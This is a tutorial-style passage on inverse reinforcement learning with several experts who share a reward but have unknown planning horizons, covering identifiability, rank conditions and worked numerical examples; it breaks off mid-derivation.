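# Inverse reinforcement learning from experts who share a reward but have unknown planning horizons

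## Rewards, discount factors and what observed behaviour reveals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which someone specifies a reward, a number attached to each thing that can happen, and an agent learns to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an expert who already behaves well and tries to infer the reward that the expert is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested that a machine might use this to learn a skill from someone who has it, and that a scientist might use it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

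Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing an optimal controller. Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to infer people's utility functions from their choices. In a harder version, several experts share a reward but have different discount factors, none of which the observer knows.

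### The Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, a description of repeated decisions with five ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations the expert can be in;
- a set of actions available in each state;
- the transition dynamics T(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ next after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s′), here the number the expert collects on reaching state s′;
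- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing.

A discount factor γ encodes a planning horizon by giving less weight to rewards that are further away. An expert with γ = 0.9 values a reward of 10 that arrives after three steps at 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, while an expert with γ = 0.5 values it at 1.25. A steady income of 1 per step forever, starting now, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the first expert and 2 for the second. The smaller γ is, the sooner future rewards become negligible.

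A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards for an expert who follows the policy. The Q-function asks a slightly different question, namely what the expert can expect after taking some particular action a first and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′) + γ V(s′) ], summed over all next states s′

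The bracket adds the expert's immediate reward to what the expert expects later, and the choice of action depends only on the sum. An observer who sees the choices therefore cannot directly separate the two parts. Cao and colleagues regard this as the fundamental difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning.

Some papers define the reward on the state and action, r(s, a), and others on the whole transition, r(s, a, s′). As long as the dynamics stay fixed, averaging over next states turns the second form into the first. The choice still affects how much an observer can recover.

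### Experts who always choose the best action, and experts who mostly do

An exactly optimal expert takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, and typically uses only one action per state. The observer therefore learns which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. A small change in the reward or discount factor often leaves the behaviour unchanged, and a slightly larger change then alters it abruptly.

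The alternative is an entropy-regularised expert, who earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Entropy measures the randomness of a choice: it is zero when the expert always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. At each step this expert receives the ordinary reward plus λ times the entropy of the current choice, where λ is the temperature. The policy that maximises the expected discounted total has a simple form, the softmax:

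π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), summed over all actions a′

The Q-function in this formula also includes the entropy bonuses that the expert expects to earn later. Suppose a state offers two actions with Q-values 3 and 2. At λ = 1 the expert takes the better action about 73 per cent of the time. At λ = 10 it does so about 52 per cent of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9 per cent. As λ goes to zero, the expert becomes exactly optimal.

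For the observer, the noise is a gift. Take logarithms and the formula becomes

λ · log[ π(a | s) / π(b | s) ] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

The left side contains the log-odds of the two actions (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), which the observer can estimate by counting how often the expert takes each one. The right side is the exact gap between their Q-values. An expert who sometimes takes the worse action therefore reveals how much worse it is, unlike an expert who never does. Doubling both the temperature λ and every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine the scale of the rewards. For this reason, the theory generally takes λ as known.

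All this depends on experts deviating from the best action exactly as the softmax model specifies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) similarly warns that when people make noisy comparisons between sequences of events, the noise can be used to infer magnitudes only because of its assumed mathematical form. The same caution seems right for noisy actions.

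### Why perfect data do not settle the reward

If an observer can watch indefinitely and sees every action in every state again and again, they can estimate the policy and the transition dynamics to any accuracy by counting. The remaining inverse problem is to infer which reward produced that policy under those dynamics.

Several rewards are always consistent with the expert's behaviour, and some of them give no information about what the expert wants. If the reward is the same constant everywhere, every policy collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A reward of 1 for copying the expert's action and 0 for any other action also makes the expert optimal. The entropy-regularised model usually rules out the constant reward, since it would make the expert choose actions uniformly at random. But the model cannot rule out a constant added to a real reward, because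 in a process that runs for ever the addition raises all Q-values equally.

A less obvious source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way of giving learning agents helpful intermediate rewards. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, with zero for states where the process ends. Then replace the reward by

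r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The expert receives γΦ on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it one step later, and the two cancel when discounted to the same moment. The total discounted reward along any path therefore changes only by −Φ of the starting state. No choice of action can alter that term, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

A walker with γ = 0.9 stands in a lobby. Stepping into the café gives an immediate reward of 6. Stepping into the corridor gives no reward, but the corridor leads to a garden, which gives 10 one step later. No reward follows the café or the garden. The garden route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the walker takes it. If we then assign the corridor a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0, entering the corridor gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going on to the garden gives 10 − 5 = 5. The route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and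 the café still gives 6. The walker makes the same choice under both sets of rewards, so someone watching cannot tell whether entering the corridor is rewarding in itself.

Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward remains undetermined when experts are entropy-regularised. With n states and k actions, a reward of the form r(s, a) consists of nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. With four states and three actions, there are 12 unknowns and 8 observations. The shortfall is always n, or one number per state, which is also the size of a potential function. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards on whole transitions, showing that a softmax policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among next states that keeps the average for each state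 and action. Exactly optimal policies leave a larger set of possible rewards, because the sizes of the Q-value gaps are also undetermined.

A reward that depends only on the state reached has n unknown values, and adding a shaping term would generally make it depend on the state being left as well. Restricting the reward to the state reached can therefore remove much of the ambiguity, provided that the observer knows γ.

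### Why not just copy the expert?

These issues matter little if the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, because any reward that fits the behaviour will do, and so will a copy of the policy with no reward. They become a problem when the environment changes.

Cao and colleagues connect this to the work of the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules are their best responses to their circumstances. When a government changes those circumstances, the rules change too, and a model fitted to the old rules predicts badly. A policy is such a rule. A commuter's policy of crossing the same bridge every day is useless on the day the bridge closes, but an observer who knows that the commuter wants to get to work quickly can still predict the detour.

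But the observer needs the right reward for this, and rewards that agree perfectly in one environment can disagree in another. An action might lead to state A or state B with equal chance. One candidate reward gives 10 for reaching A this way and nothing for B, and another does the reverse. Both average 5, so the expert behaves identically under either. If the chance of A rises to 90 per cent, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues show that the disagreement has no limit. Whenever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can be found with any chosen average in the new one. This is a worst case over very flexible rewards, and a simpler class of rewards would allow less disagreement.

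Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics, and that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, it is the only change to the reward that does so without further assumptions about the environment. The guarantee covers shaping terms that depend on the state the expert actually reaches. An algorithm that learns a reward for each state and action stores an average of those terms under the old dynamics, and that average can be wrong under new ones. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a shaped reward may speed up learning in the original environment and then fail to produce optimal behaviour in a different one. A reward that avoids this problem is called "disentangled", which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as leading to the same optimal policy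 as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question.

The guarantee also holds only for one discount factor, because γ appears in the shaping formula. If the walker in the lobby is instead impatient, with γ = 0.5, the garden route is worth 5 under the original reward, so the walker goes to the café for 6. Under the shaped reward, the garden route is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so the walker chooses the garden. The two rewards therefore lead to opposite choices by the impatient walker, although no amount of watching the patient walker could tell them apart.

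A reward learned from one expert may therefore be misleading when applied to someone with a different horizon. But watching both walkers would expose the difference. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward and different, known discount factors can be enough to determine that reward up to a constant.

### Several experts with unknown horizons

In practice, the observer doesn't know the experts' discount factors. Researchers usually choose one from knowledge of the field and then learn the reward as if it were correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and poses the following problem.

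The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition dynamics T and K policies, π₁ to π_K, one from each expert. The experts share a reward r, which depends only on the state reached, but their discount factors, γ₁ to γ_K, are all different. The observer knows neither r nor any of the discount factors. The task is to find one reward and K distinct discount factors such that each policy π_k is optimal for that reward with discount factor γ_k. The meaning of "optimal" depends on which of the two models of an expert is used, and Yao and colleagues built one algorithm for each.

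A solution to the problem is any combination of a reward and a set of discount factors that reproduces the experts' behaviour, whether or not it is the true one. These solutions make up the feasible set, which always contains the true combination if the experts behave as the model assumes. Whether the set contains other combinations, and how wrong they are, depends on the dynamics and the number of experts.

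Some other methods for learning from mixed groups of experts assume that the demonstrations differ in quality, and others assume that each expert has a different goal. Learning a separate reward for each expert is also possible, but it wastes data if the experts share one. Yao and colleagues believe that they were the first to study experts who differ only in their planning horizons.

Yao and colleagues motivate the problem with two examples from health care. In intensive care, doctors decide how quickly to wean a patient off a mechanical ventilator, and practice varies with unit protocols and the preferences of teams and individual physicians. They read more aggressive weaning as a sign of a small discount factor, because it prioritises immediate changes in the patient's state. The other example is a mobile app that helps people manage their own health, where users set short-term goals (under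 a year), long-term goals (one to two years) or maintenance goals (beyond two years).

These examples motivate the problem, but Yao and colleagues did not test their methods on either. Their experiments use three small artificial environments. The ventilator case also shows how much depends on assuming a shared reward. A doctor who weans early might be impatient, but she might equally be more worried than her colleagues about the harm of long ventilation, in which case her reward differs rather than her horizon. Yao and colleagues call the common reward a first step and leave experts who differ in both reward and horizon to future work.

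## Two experts whose discount factors are known

When the observer knows the experts' discount factors, working out what their behaviour reveals about the shared reward is a linear algebra problem. Cao and colleagues showed what an observer can learn about the reward from one entropy-regularised expert, and when a second expert provides the remaining information. Their results cover rewards of the form r(s, a).

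### What a single expert leaves open

The softmax formula has a sum over actions in its denominator. The logarithm of that sum, multiplied by λ, is the expert's value function V(s) with future entropy bonuses included. The policy is therefore π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state after action a in state s. Rearranging, and writing v for the value function, gives

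r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

If v is the expert's true value function, this formula returns the true reward. But the observer doesn't know the value function, and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that any other v fits the behaviour just as well. Whatever number v(s) we assign to each state, there is exactly one reward for which the observed policy is optimal and v is the value function.

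Adding γE[v(s′)] to the reward in the formula gives λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Dividing this by λ, exponentiating, and summing over the actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the equation that defines an entropy-regularised expert's value function. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function for this reward, and the softmax recovers the observed policy.

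The freely chosen v(s) is the one number per state that the policy leaves undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond finite sets of states and actions. The policy still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the expert never encounters.

The theorem also holds for every discount factor γ in [0, 1). With γ = 0, the formula becomes λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and an expert who ignored the future would behave exactly as observed under this reward. One expert's policy therefore contains no information about the discount factor unless the observer restricts the reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many existing methods do this implicitly by in effect treating the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted expert.

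Suppose an expert moves between two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. Each step in room B gives a reward of 1, each step in room A gives 0, and switching carries no penalty. The temperature is 1. Both rooms offer the same choices for the next step, so B is worth 1 more than A whatever the discount factor. A patient expert with γ = 0.9 discounts this difference to 0.9, so the log-odds of choosing B over A are 0.9. From either room, this expert chooses B about 71 per cent of the time.

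At least two other explanations fit equally well:

- The expert has γ = 0.9 and earns 0.9 immediately for choosing B, but gets nothing for being there.
- The expert has γ = 0.5, and being in B is worth 1.8 per step.

Further observation of the same expert cannot separate these explanations, because all of them predict the same probabilities.

### What a second expert adds

Suppose we add an impatient expert who has the same reward and is known to have γ = 0.5. If being in B is worth 1, this expert's log-odds of choosing B are 0.5, or a probability of about 62 per cent. If choosing B instead pays 0.9 immediately, the log-odds are 0.9, or about 71 per cent, the same as for the patient expert, because discounting doesn't affect immediate rewards. The observer can therefore tell the two rewards apart by how often the impatient expert chooses B.

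The general method is to write the reward formula once for each expert and set the two expressions equal:

λ log π₁(a | s) − γ₁ E[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a | s) − γ₂ E[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

The observer knows the policies, the discount factors and the transition dynamics. Only the value functions v₁ and v₂ are unknown, and they enter the equations linearly. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Once the observer has either value function, Theorem 1 gives the reward.

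In the two rooms, let c be the extra reward for staying in B compared with staying in A. Applied to staying, the reward formula gives each expert's value gap between the rooms:

v(B) − v(A) = [ c − log( π(stay | B) / π(stay | A) ) ] / (1 − γ)

If being in B is indeed worth 1, the observer finds a logarithm of 0.9 for the patient expert and 0.5 for the impatient one. The value gaps are therefore 10(c − 0.9) and 2(c − 0.5). In room A, the log-odds of switching equal the immediate advantage of switching plus γ times the value gap. Subtracting one expert's log-odds from the other's removes the immediate advantage, which they share:

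0.9 − 0.5 = 0.9 × 10(c − 0.9) − 0.5 × 2(c − 0.5) = 8c − 7.6

So c = 1, which makes both value gaps 1 and the immediate advantage of switching 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The observer has found that the experts receive a reward for being in B and no additional reward for moving there.

The calculation relies on the correct discount factors. Yao and colleagues prove that if the discount factors are wrong, the rewards that fit the data may not include the true one.

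Even two experts cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems "value-distinguishing" if nothing else can go wrong. Formally, suppose two functions w₁ and w₂ satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ E[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E[w₂(s′)] for every state and action

The pair is value-distinguishing if this forces at least one of the functions to be constant. The left side is, apart from its sign, a potential-shaping change for the first expert, and the right side is one for the second. A change in the reward is undetectable from the policies only if it is potential shaping for both experts. By Theorem 2, if the pair is value-distinguishing and some reward explains both policies, that reward is identifiable up to a constant. If no reward explains both policies, either the experts do not share one or some other assumption is wrong.

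Cao and colleagues tested this in a random environment with ten states and five actions, giving the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics. With one expert at γ = 0.95, the algorithm learned rewards that reproduced the expert's policy almost perfectly but differed clearly from the true reward. When they added a second expert at γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points. The remaining numerical error was about a tenth of the error with one expert.

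### A rank test

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to verify directly because it covers all possible pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state, and let I be the identity matrix. The calculation uses a larger matrix, formed by placing I − γ₁T_a and −(I − γ₂T_a) side by side for each action and stacking the results. Each row holds the coefficients of one equation in the 2n unknown values.

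The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, which here is the number of independent equations. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank cannot reach 2n because the equations leave the constant undetermined. The result also covers experts who act in environments with different dynamics. With three experts, the required rank is 3n − 1.

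For the two rooms, with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5, the matrix is:

| Action and room | v₁(A) | v₁(B) | v₂(A) | v₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Switch from A | 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch from B | −0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The two "stay" rows have the same sum as the two "switch" rows, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, which is the 2 × 2 − 1 that the test requires.

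If the experts share their dynamics, the test becomes simpler. Take two candidate solutions that both fit the data, and let w₁ and w₂ be the differences between their value functions. These differences must satisfy

w₁ − w₂ = T_a (γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. The expression in brackets assigns a score to each state, so the expected score of the next state must be the same for every action. If only constant scores have this property, it follows by algebra that w₁ and w₂ are constant too, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

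By their Corollary 5, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if a stack of matrix differences has rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The stack has one difference for each action other than the first, equal to the first action's transition matrix minus that action's. In the two rooms, the matrix for "stay" has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix for "switch" has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the negative of the first, so the rank is 1, as required for two states.

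The condition depends on whether the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, not on the values of the discount factors, as long as those differ. In principle, it makes no difference whether they are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.89.

Rolland and colleagues also point out that the same condition is enough to recover the reward from a single expert with a known discount factor, if the observer is certain that the reward does not depend on the action. The reward then cancels when the observer compares two actions in the same state, leaving only the differences in future value. With one expert, the observer must assume the right restriction on the reward, but a second expert makes this assumption unnecessary. In the two rooms, an observer who assumes that the reward depends on the room the expert is in infers 1 for room B, while one who assumes that it depends on the room the expert reaches infers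 0.9.

Cao and colleagues consider a class of problems in which the state is a single number that changes linearly with the action and with random noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the state and the action. An observer who knows that the reward has this form can determine it up to a constant from any two experts whose discount factors are known and different.

A single expert with a deadline can sometimes replace several experts. When the expert has a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy changes as the end approaches, so the observer sees how the same expert behaves with a long future and with a short one. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the observer knows the reward for the final state and the available action sequences lead to varied enough state visits. The observer then has to watch many separate runs, whereas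 one long run would be enough in a process without a deadline.

### The test in practice

Rolland and colleagues applied the rank test to 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. The matrix had rank 35 every time, which is 2 × 18 − 1. Random transition probabilities almost never produce the coincidences that make the test fail, so this result confirms the theory but is weak evidence about environments with more structure.

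Their more demanding case is a 10 × 10 gridworld in which an agent tries to move up, down, left or right but sometimes lands on a random neighbouring square instead. The reward depends on the square and the direction, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. When two experts had different discount factors and the same dynamics, the condition of Corollary 5 held and the algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant. It also recovered the reward up to a constant when both experts had a discount factor of 0.9 but different amounts of noise in their movements (20 and 40 per cent).

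Identification failed in an investment model from corporate finance. A firm chooses how much to invest, and its profits depend on its capital and on a productivity shock that it cannot control. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of the shock, there are 400 states, so identification requires rank 799. Rolland and colleagues observed two firms whose shocks differed in volatility and found a rank of only 552. The firms had the same discount factor, but the productivity shock would also prevent identification from experts whose discount factors differ.

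### Variables that no action can influence

Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the expert's actions or the rest of the state. For a farmer, the weather is such a variable. They prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if each has a different discount factor and different dynamics.

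Suppose we add 100 to the farmer's reward on every dry day. This raises the farmer's expected future reward by the same amount whatever they do, because their actions don't affect how likely dry days are. Their choices therefore stay the same. Patient and impatient farmers value future dry days differently, but that difference doesn't affect their choices either. The observer may still learn that the farmer prefers harvesting to resting on a dry day, since that is a choice between actions, but can't learn how much the farmer likes dry days themselves.

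Real problems are full of such variables. A patient's age affects how a doctor treats them, but the treatment doesn't change it.

In the investment model, this argument explains only part of the missing rank. The observer can add a separate constant for each of the 20 levels of the shock, which accounts for 19 of the 247 dimensions missing beyond the usual constant. The remaining 228 must come from other features of the model, which Rolland and colleagues do not examine.

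One remedy is to restrict the reward to a weighted sum of known features. For the firm, the features were output, capital after depreciation, and investment. The unknowns were the two value functions and the three weights, a total of 803 numbers, and the matrix had rank 803. This identifies the reward exactly, with no unknown additive constant, because no weighted sum of the three features gives the same number everywhere. The algorithm recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1. However, it was given the correct features, including the curvature of the production function, which an outside observer would have to estimate or assume.

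### Predicting a new expert without knowing the whole reward

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need the full reward. The observer cannot discover the farmer's liking for dry days, but it never affects a decision, so a wrong guess about it does not make the predictions less accurate.

Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues gives the exact condition under which every reward that fits two observed experts also produces optimal behaviour for a third. The third expert adds n unknowns, one value for each state. If this expert's equations raise the rank by exactly n, they determine only these values and add no constraint on the reward, so any reward learned from the first two experts produces optimal behaviour for the third. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the first two experts perfectly but leads to suboptimal behaviour for the third.

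When all three experts share the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors, Corollary 12 gives a sufficient condition, which is that some action's transition matrix commutes with those of all the other actions. This means that taking that action just before or just after any other leads to the same probabilities for the resulting state. An action that leaves every state unchanged, such as "stay" in the two rooms, always meets the condition. When any action meets it, the only reward changes that can leave two experts' behavior the same are bonuses for quantities whose expected value no action can alter. Those bonuses would not affect the behavior of an expert with any other discount factor either.

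Without a commuting action, the prediction can fail. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions:

| Current state | Next state after action 1 (probability of 1, 2, 3) | Next state after action 2 (probability of 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

From any given state, both actions lead to state 3 with the same probability. The stacked differences therefore have rank 1, but identification requires rank 2. The probability of moving to state 3 still depends on the current state, so an action taken now can affect the chance of reaching it two steps later, which means state 3 isn't exogenous.

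With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, for instance, one can add −26.7, −14.95 and 45.75 to the rewards for action 1 in the three states, and −27.6, −13.15 and 47.55 to those for action 2, without changing either expert's behaviour. But an expert with γ = 0, who considers only immediate rewards, would behave differently. At a temperature of 1, their log-odds of taking action 1 rise by 0.9 in state 1 and fall by 1.8 in the other two states. The first two experts' behaviour doesn't limit the size of the error in the reward, although the additions are much larger than their effect, which suggests that a modest error would do little damage here.

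The commuting condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the gridworld, moves do not quite commute, because an agent that tries to leave the grid stays where it is. Two experts with different discount factors were still enough to predict behaviour under a third discount factor. When Rolland and colleagues added a random wind as an exogenous variable, they could not identify the reward, but two experts were again enough to predict behaviour under a new discount factor. Predicting behaviour under a new distribution of winds took four experts. They conjecture that the number of experts needed for this depends on how many directions the wind can take.

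### When the policies and dynamics are only estimates

All these conditions assume that the policies and transition probabilities are known exactly. In practice the observer estimates them from limited data, and a matrix can pass the rank test while being very close to one that fails.

In the two-room example, the coefficient of c in the final equation is 8 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 0.91 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Suppose the observer overestimates the logarithm of the patient expert's probability of staying in B by 0.01 and solves the equation as before. The error in c is then about 0.011 in the first case and 0.099 in the second. Reducing the typical error in the logarithm to 0.01 takes roughly 4,000 observed choices in room B, and halving it again takes four times as many.

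Cao and colleagues recommend checking the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constant. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, small errors in the data become large errors in the reward. In the two rooms, the rank is 3 whether the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.89, but the second smallest singular value is about 0.33 in the first case and only 0.0075 in the second.

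Rolland and colleagues turn this into a safety margin for estimated dynamics. If the error in each transition matrix is at most ε, and σ is the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, the true environment is certain to pass the test when

σ > ε · √(2k) · max(γ₁, γ₂)

where k is again the number of actions. For the two rooms, this allows an error of about 0.18 with the widely separated discount factors, but only 0.004 with the close ones.

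That margin guarantees that the reward is identifiable in principle, but not that the learned reward will be accurate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show this with two experts who share a discount factor of 0.9 but face different dynamics. Both want to be in state 1. In one environment their actions have no effect, and in the other a single action in state 0 slightly changes the chance of staying there. The two experts pass the rank test however small that change is. But both behave almost randomly, so their behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite of their reward. An observer with limited data could easily learn that opposite reward, and a policy trained on it does badly in a new environment where actions have real consequences.

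Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with angles between the sets of shaping changes that each expert cannot detect. Wider angles allow less accurate data. Their guarantees concern experts with different dynamics, but the two rooms suggest that similar discount factors cause the same problem.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds how much errors in an estimated policy affect the estimated reward, though only for a single environment and for one particular choice among the rewards that fit. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the observer choose which environments to watch the expert in. Their algorithm cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one whose demonstrations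 would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They vary only the dynamics, but an observer with a choice of experts might similarly look for those whose discount factors are far apart.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank conditions to other models of randomised choice, in which the bonus for unpredictability takes a different mathematical form. The conditions do not extend to experts who always take the best action, or to experts who pick an action at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise take the best one. Neither kind of expert reveals the gaps between Q-values that the equations need, and more data from experts who always take the best action would not help.

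## A small reward now or a larger one later, with unknown discount factors

An observer who doesn't know the experts' discount factors has to infer them from the same choices that reveal the reward. A single decision shows why this is hard. An expert can take a reward x now, or walk through an empty corridor and collect a reward y one step later, and has no other choices to make. The observer knows the layout and that every other reward is zero, but doesn't know x, y or the expert's discount factor γ.

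Taking the early reward is worth x, and waiting is worth γy. For an entropy-regularised expert with a temperature of 1, the log-odds of waiting are therefore

γy − x

with no later entropy bonuses to add, since the expert makes no later choices.

Suppose that x is 2 and y is 10, and that three experts with discount factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 face this decision many times. Their log-odds of waiting are 1, 3 and 7, so they wait about 73, 95 and 99.9 per cent of the time. An observer who counts for long enough will find these numbers. (It takes a while for the most patient expert, who takes the early reward only about once in 1,100 decisions.) But a quite different set of rewards and discount factors produces exactly the same behaviour:

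| Expert | True account: x = 2, y = 10 | Rival account: x = 10, y = 20 | Log-odds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | γ = 0.3, so 3 − 2 | γ = 0.55, so 11 − 10 | 1 |
| Middle | γ = 0.5, so 5 − 2 | γ = 0.65, so 13 − 10 | 3 |
| Patient | γ = 0.9, so 9 − 2 | γ = 0.85, so 17 − 10 | 7 |

The later reward is five times the early one in the true account but only twice the early one in the rival account, where the experts also differ much less in patience. More data on this decision can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same choice probabilities.

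A researcher who fixes the discount factors in advance may not discover that they are wrong. With only the impatient and middle experts, any two different discount factors fit the data. For example, assuming 0.9 and 0.95 gives y = 40 and x = 35, which fits both experts exactly. The patient expert adds one check. The log-odds rise by 2 from the impatient expert to the middle one and by 4 from the middle to the patient, so the second gap in discount factors must be twice the first. The rival account passes this check. Discount factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 fail it, so no values of x and y fit all three experts.

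### All the accounts that fit

The rival account belongs to a large family. Choose any number b and any number a other than zero, and make three replacements:

- γ becomes aγ + b, for every expert;
- y becomes y/a;
- x becomes x + by/a.

The new log-odds of waiting are

(aγ + b) · y/a − (x + by/a) = γy + by/a − x − by/a = γy − x

which is what they were before. The rival account has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

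The number b raises every expert's discount factor by the same amount. For example, adding 0.1 to every discount factor makes a later reward of 10 worth 1 more to each expert, and adding 1 to the early reward cancels this out. The number a stretches or shrinks the differences between the experts' discount factors, and changing the size of the later reward compensates for this.

Watching more experts doesn't help determine a and b, because the same values work for all of them. Each new expert adds one observation, their log-odds, and one unknown, their discount factor.

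The rewards x and y are limited only by the requirement that discount factors lie between 0 and 1. For any proposed x and y, an expert's discount factor must be (log-odds + x) / y. If the later reward is positive, all three discount factors are valid whenever x is at least −1 and y is greater than x + 7, so both rewards can be arbitrarily large. Another expert narrows this region only if their log-odds fall outside the range from 1 to 7. For instance, an expert with γ = 0 would have log-odds of −2, from which the observer could infer that x is at least 2, but neither reward would have an upper limit.

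If a is positive, the replacements preserve the order of the experts' patience and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. A negative a reverses the order and turns the rewards into penalties. With a = −1 and b = 1, the discount factors become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the early outcome is a loss of 8 and the later one is a loss of 10. The expert who waits most often is now the least patient, and accepts a larger loss later to avoid a smaller one today. An observer who knows that the later outcome is good can rule out a negative a and rank the experts by patience. To learn the rewards as well, the observer would need two of the discount factors from another source, which would fix a and b.

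Experts who always take the best action reveal even less. All three would wait, because their discount factors exceed x/y, which is 0.2. The observer would learn that each discount factor exceeds x/y without learning the value of x/y, and couldn't tell the experts apart.

### What happens when the wait gets longer

None of this matters for predicting the same experts in the same decision. Now suppose that the corridor becomes longer, so that the later reward arrives after two steps. The log-odds of waiting become γ²y − x, and the two accounts disagree:

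| Expert | True log-odds | Chance of waiting | Log-odds in the rival account | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | −1.1 | 25% | −3.95 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 62% | −1.55 | 18% |
| Patient | 6.1 | 99.8% | 4.45 | 98.8% |

The middle expert usually waits for the larger reward, but an observer who had settled on the rival account would predict that they usually take the smaller one. The same observer would predict the impatient expert's choice correctly, but with far too much confidence.

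Other accounts in the family do worse. The middle expert's discount factor must be (3 + x)/y, so the log-odds after the change are (3 + x)²/y − x. If the later reward is positive, the log-odds stay below 5/3 and approach it as x falls to −1 and y to 6. They have no lower limit, because x can be large and y much larger still. So after watching any number of decisions with the short corridor, the observer can say only that the middle expert will wait less than about 84 per cent of the time when the corridor is longer.

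### Seeing the same reward at two delays

The observer can escape this by watching the experts in both versions of the decision, provided that the later reward is the same in each. Write p for an expert's log-odds of waiting when the reward is one step away, and q for their log-odds when it is two steps away:

p = γy − x

q = γ²y − x

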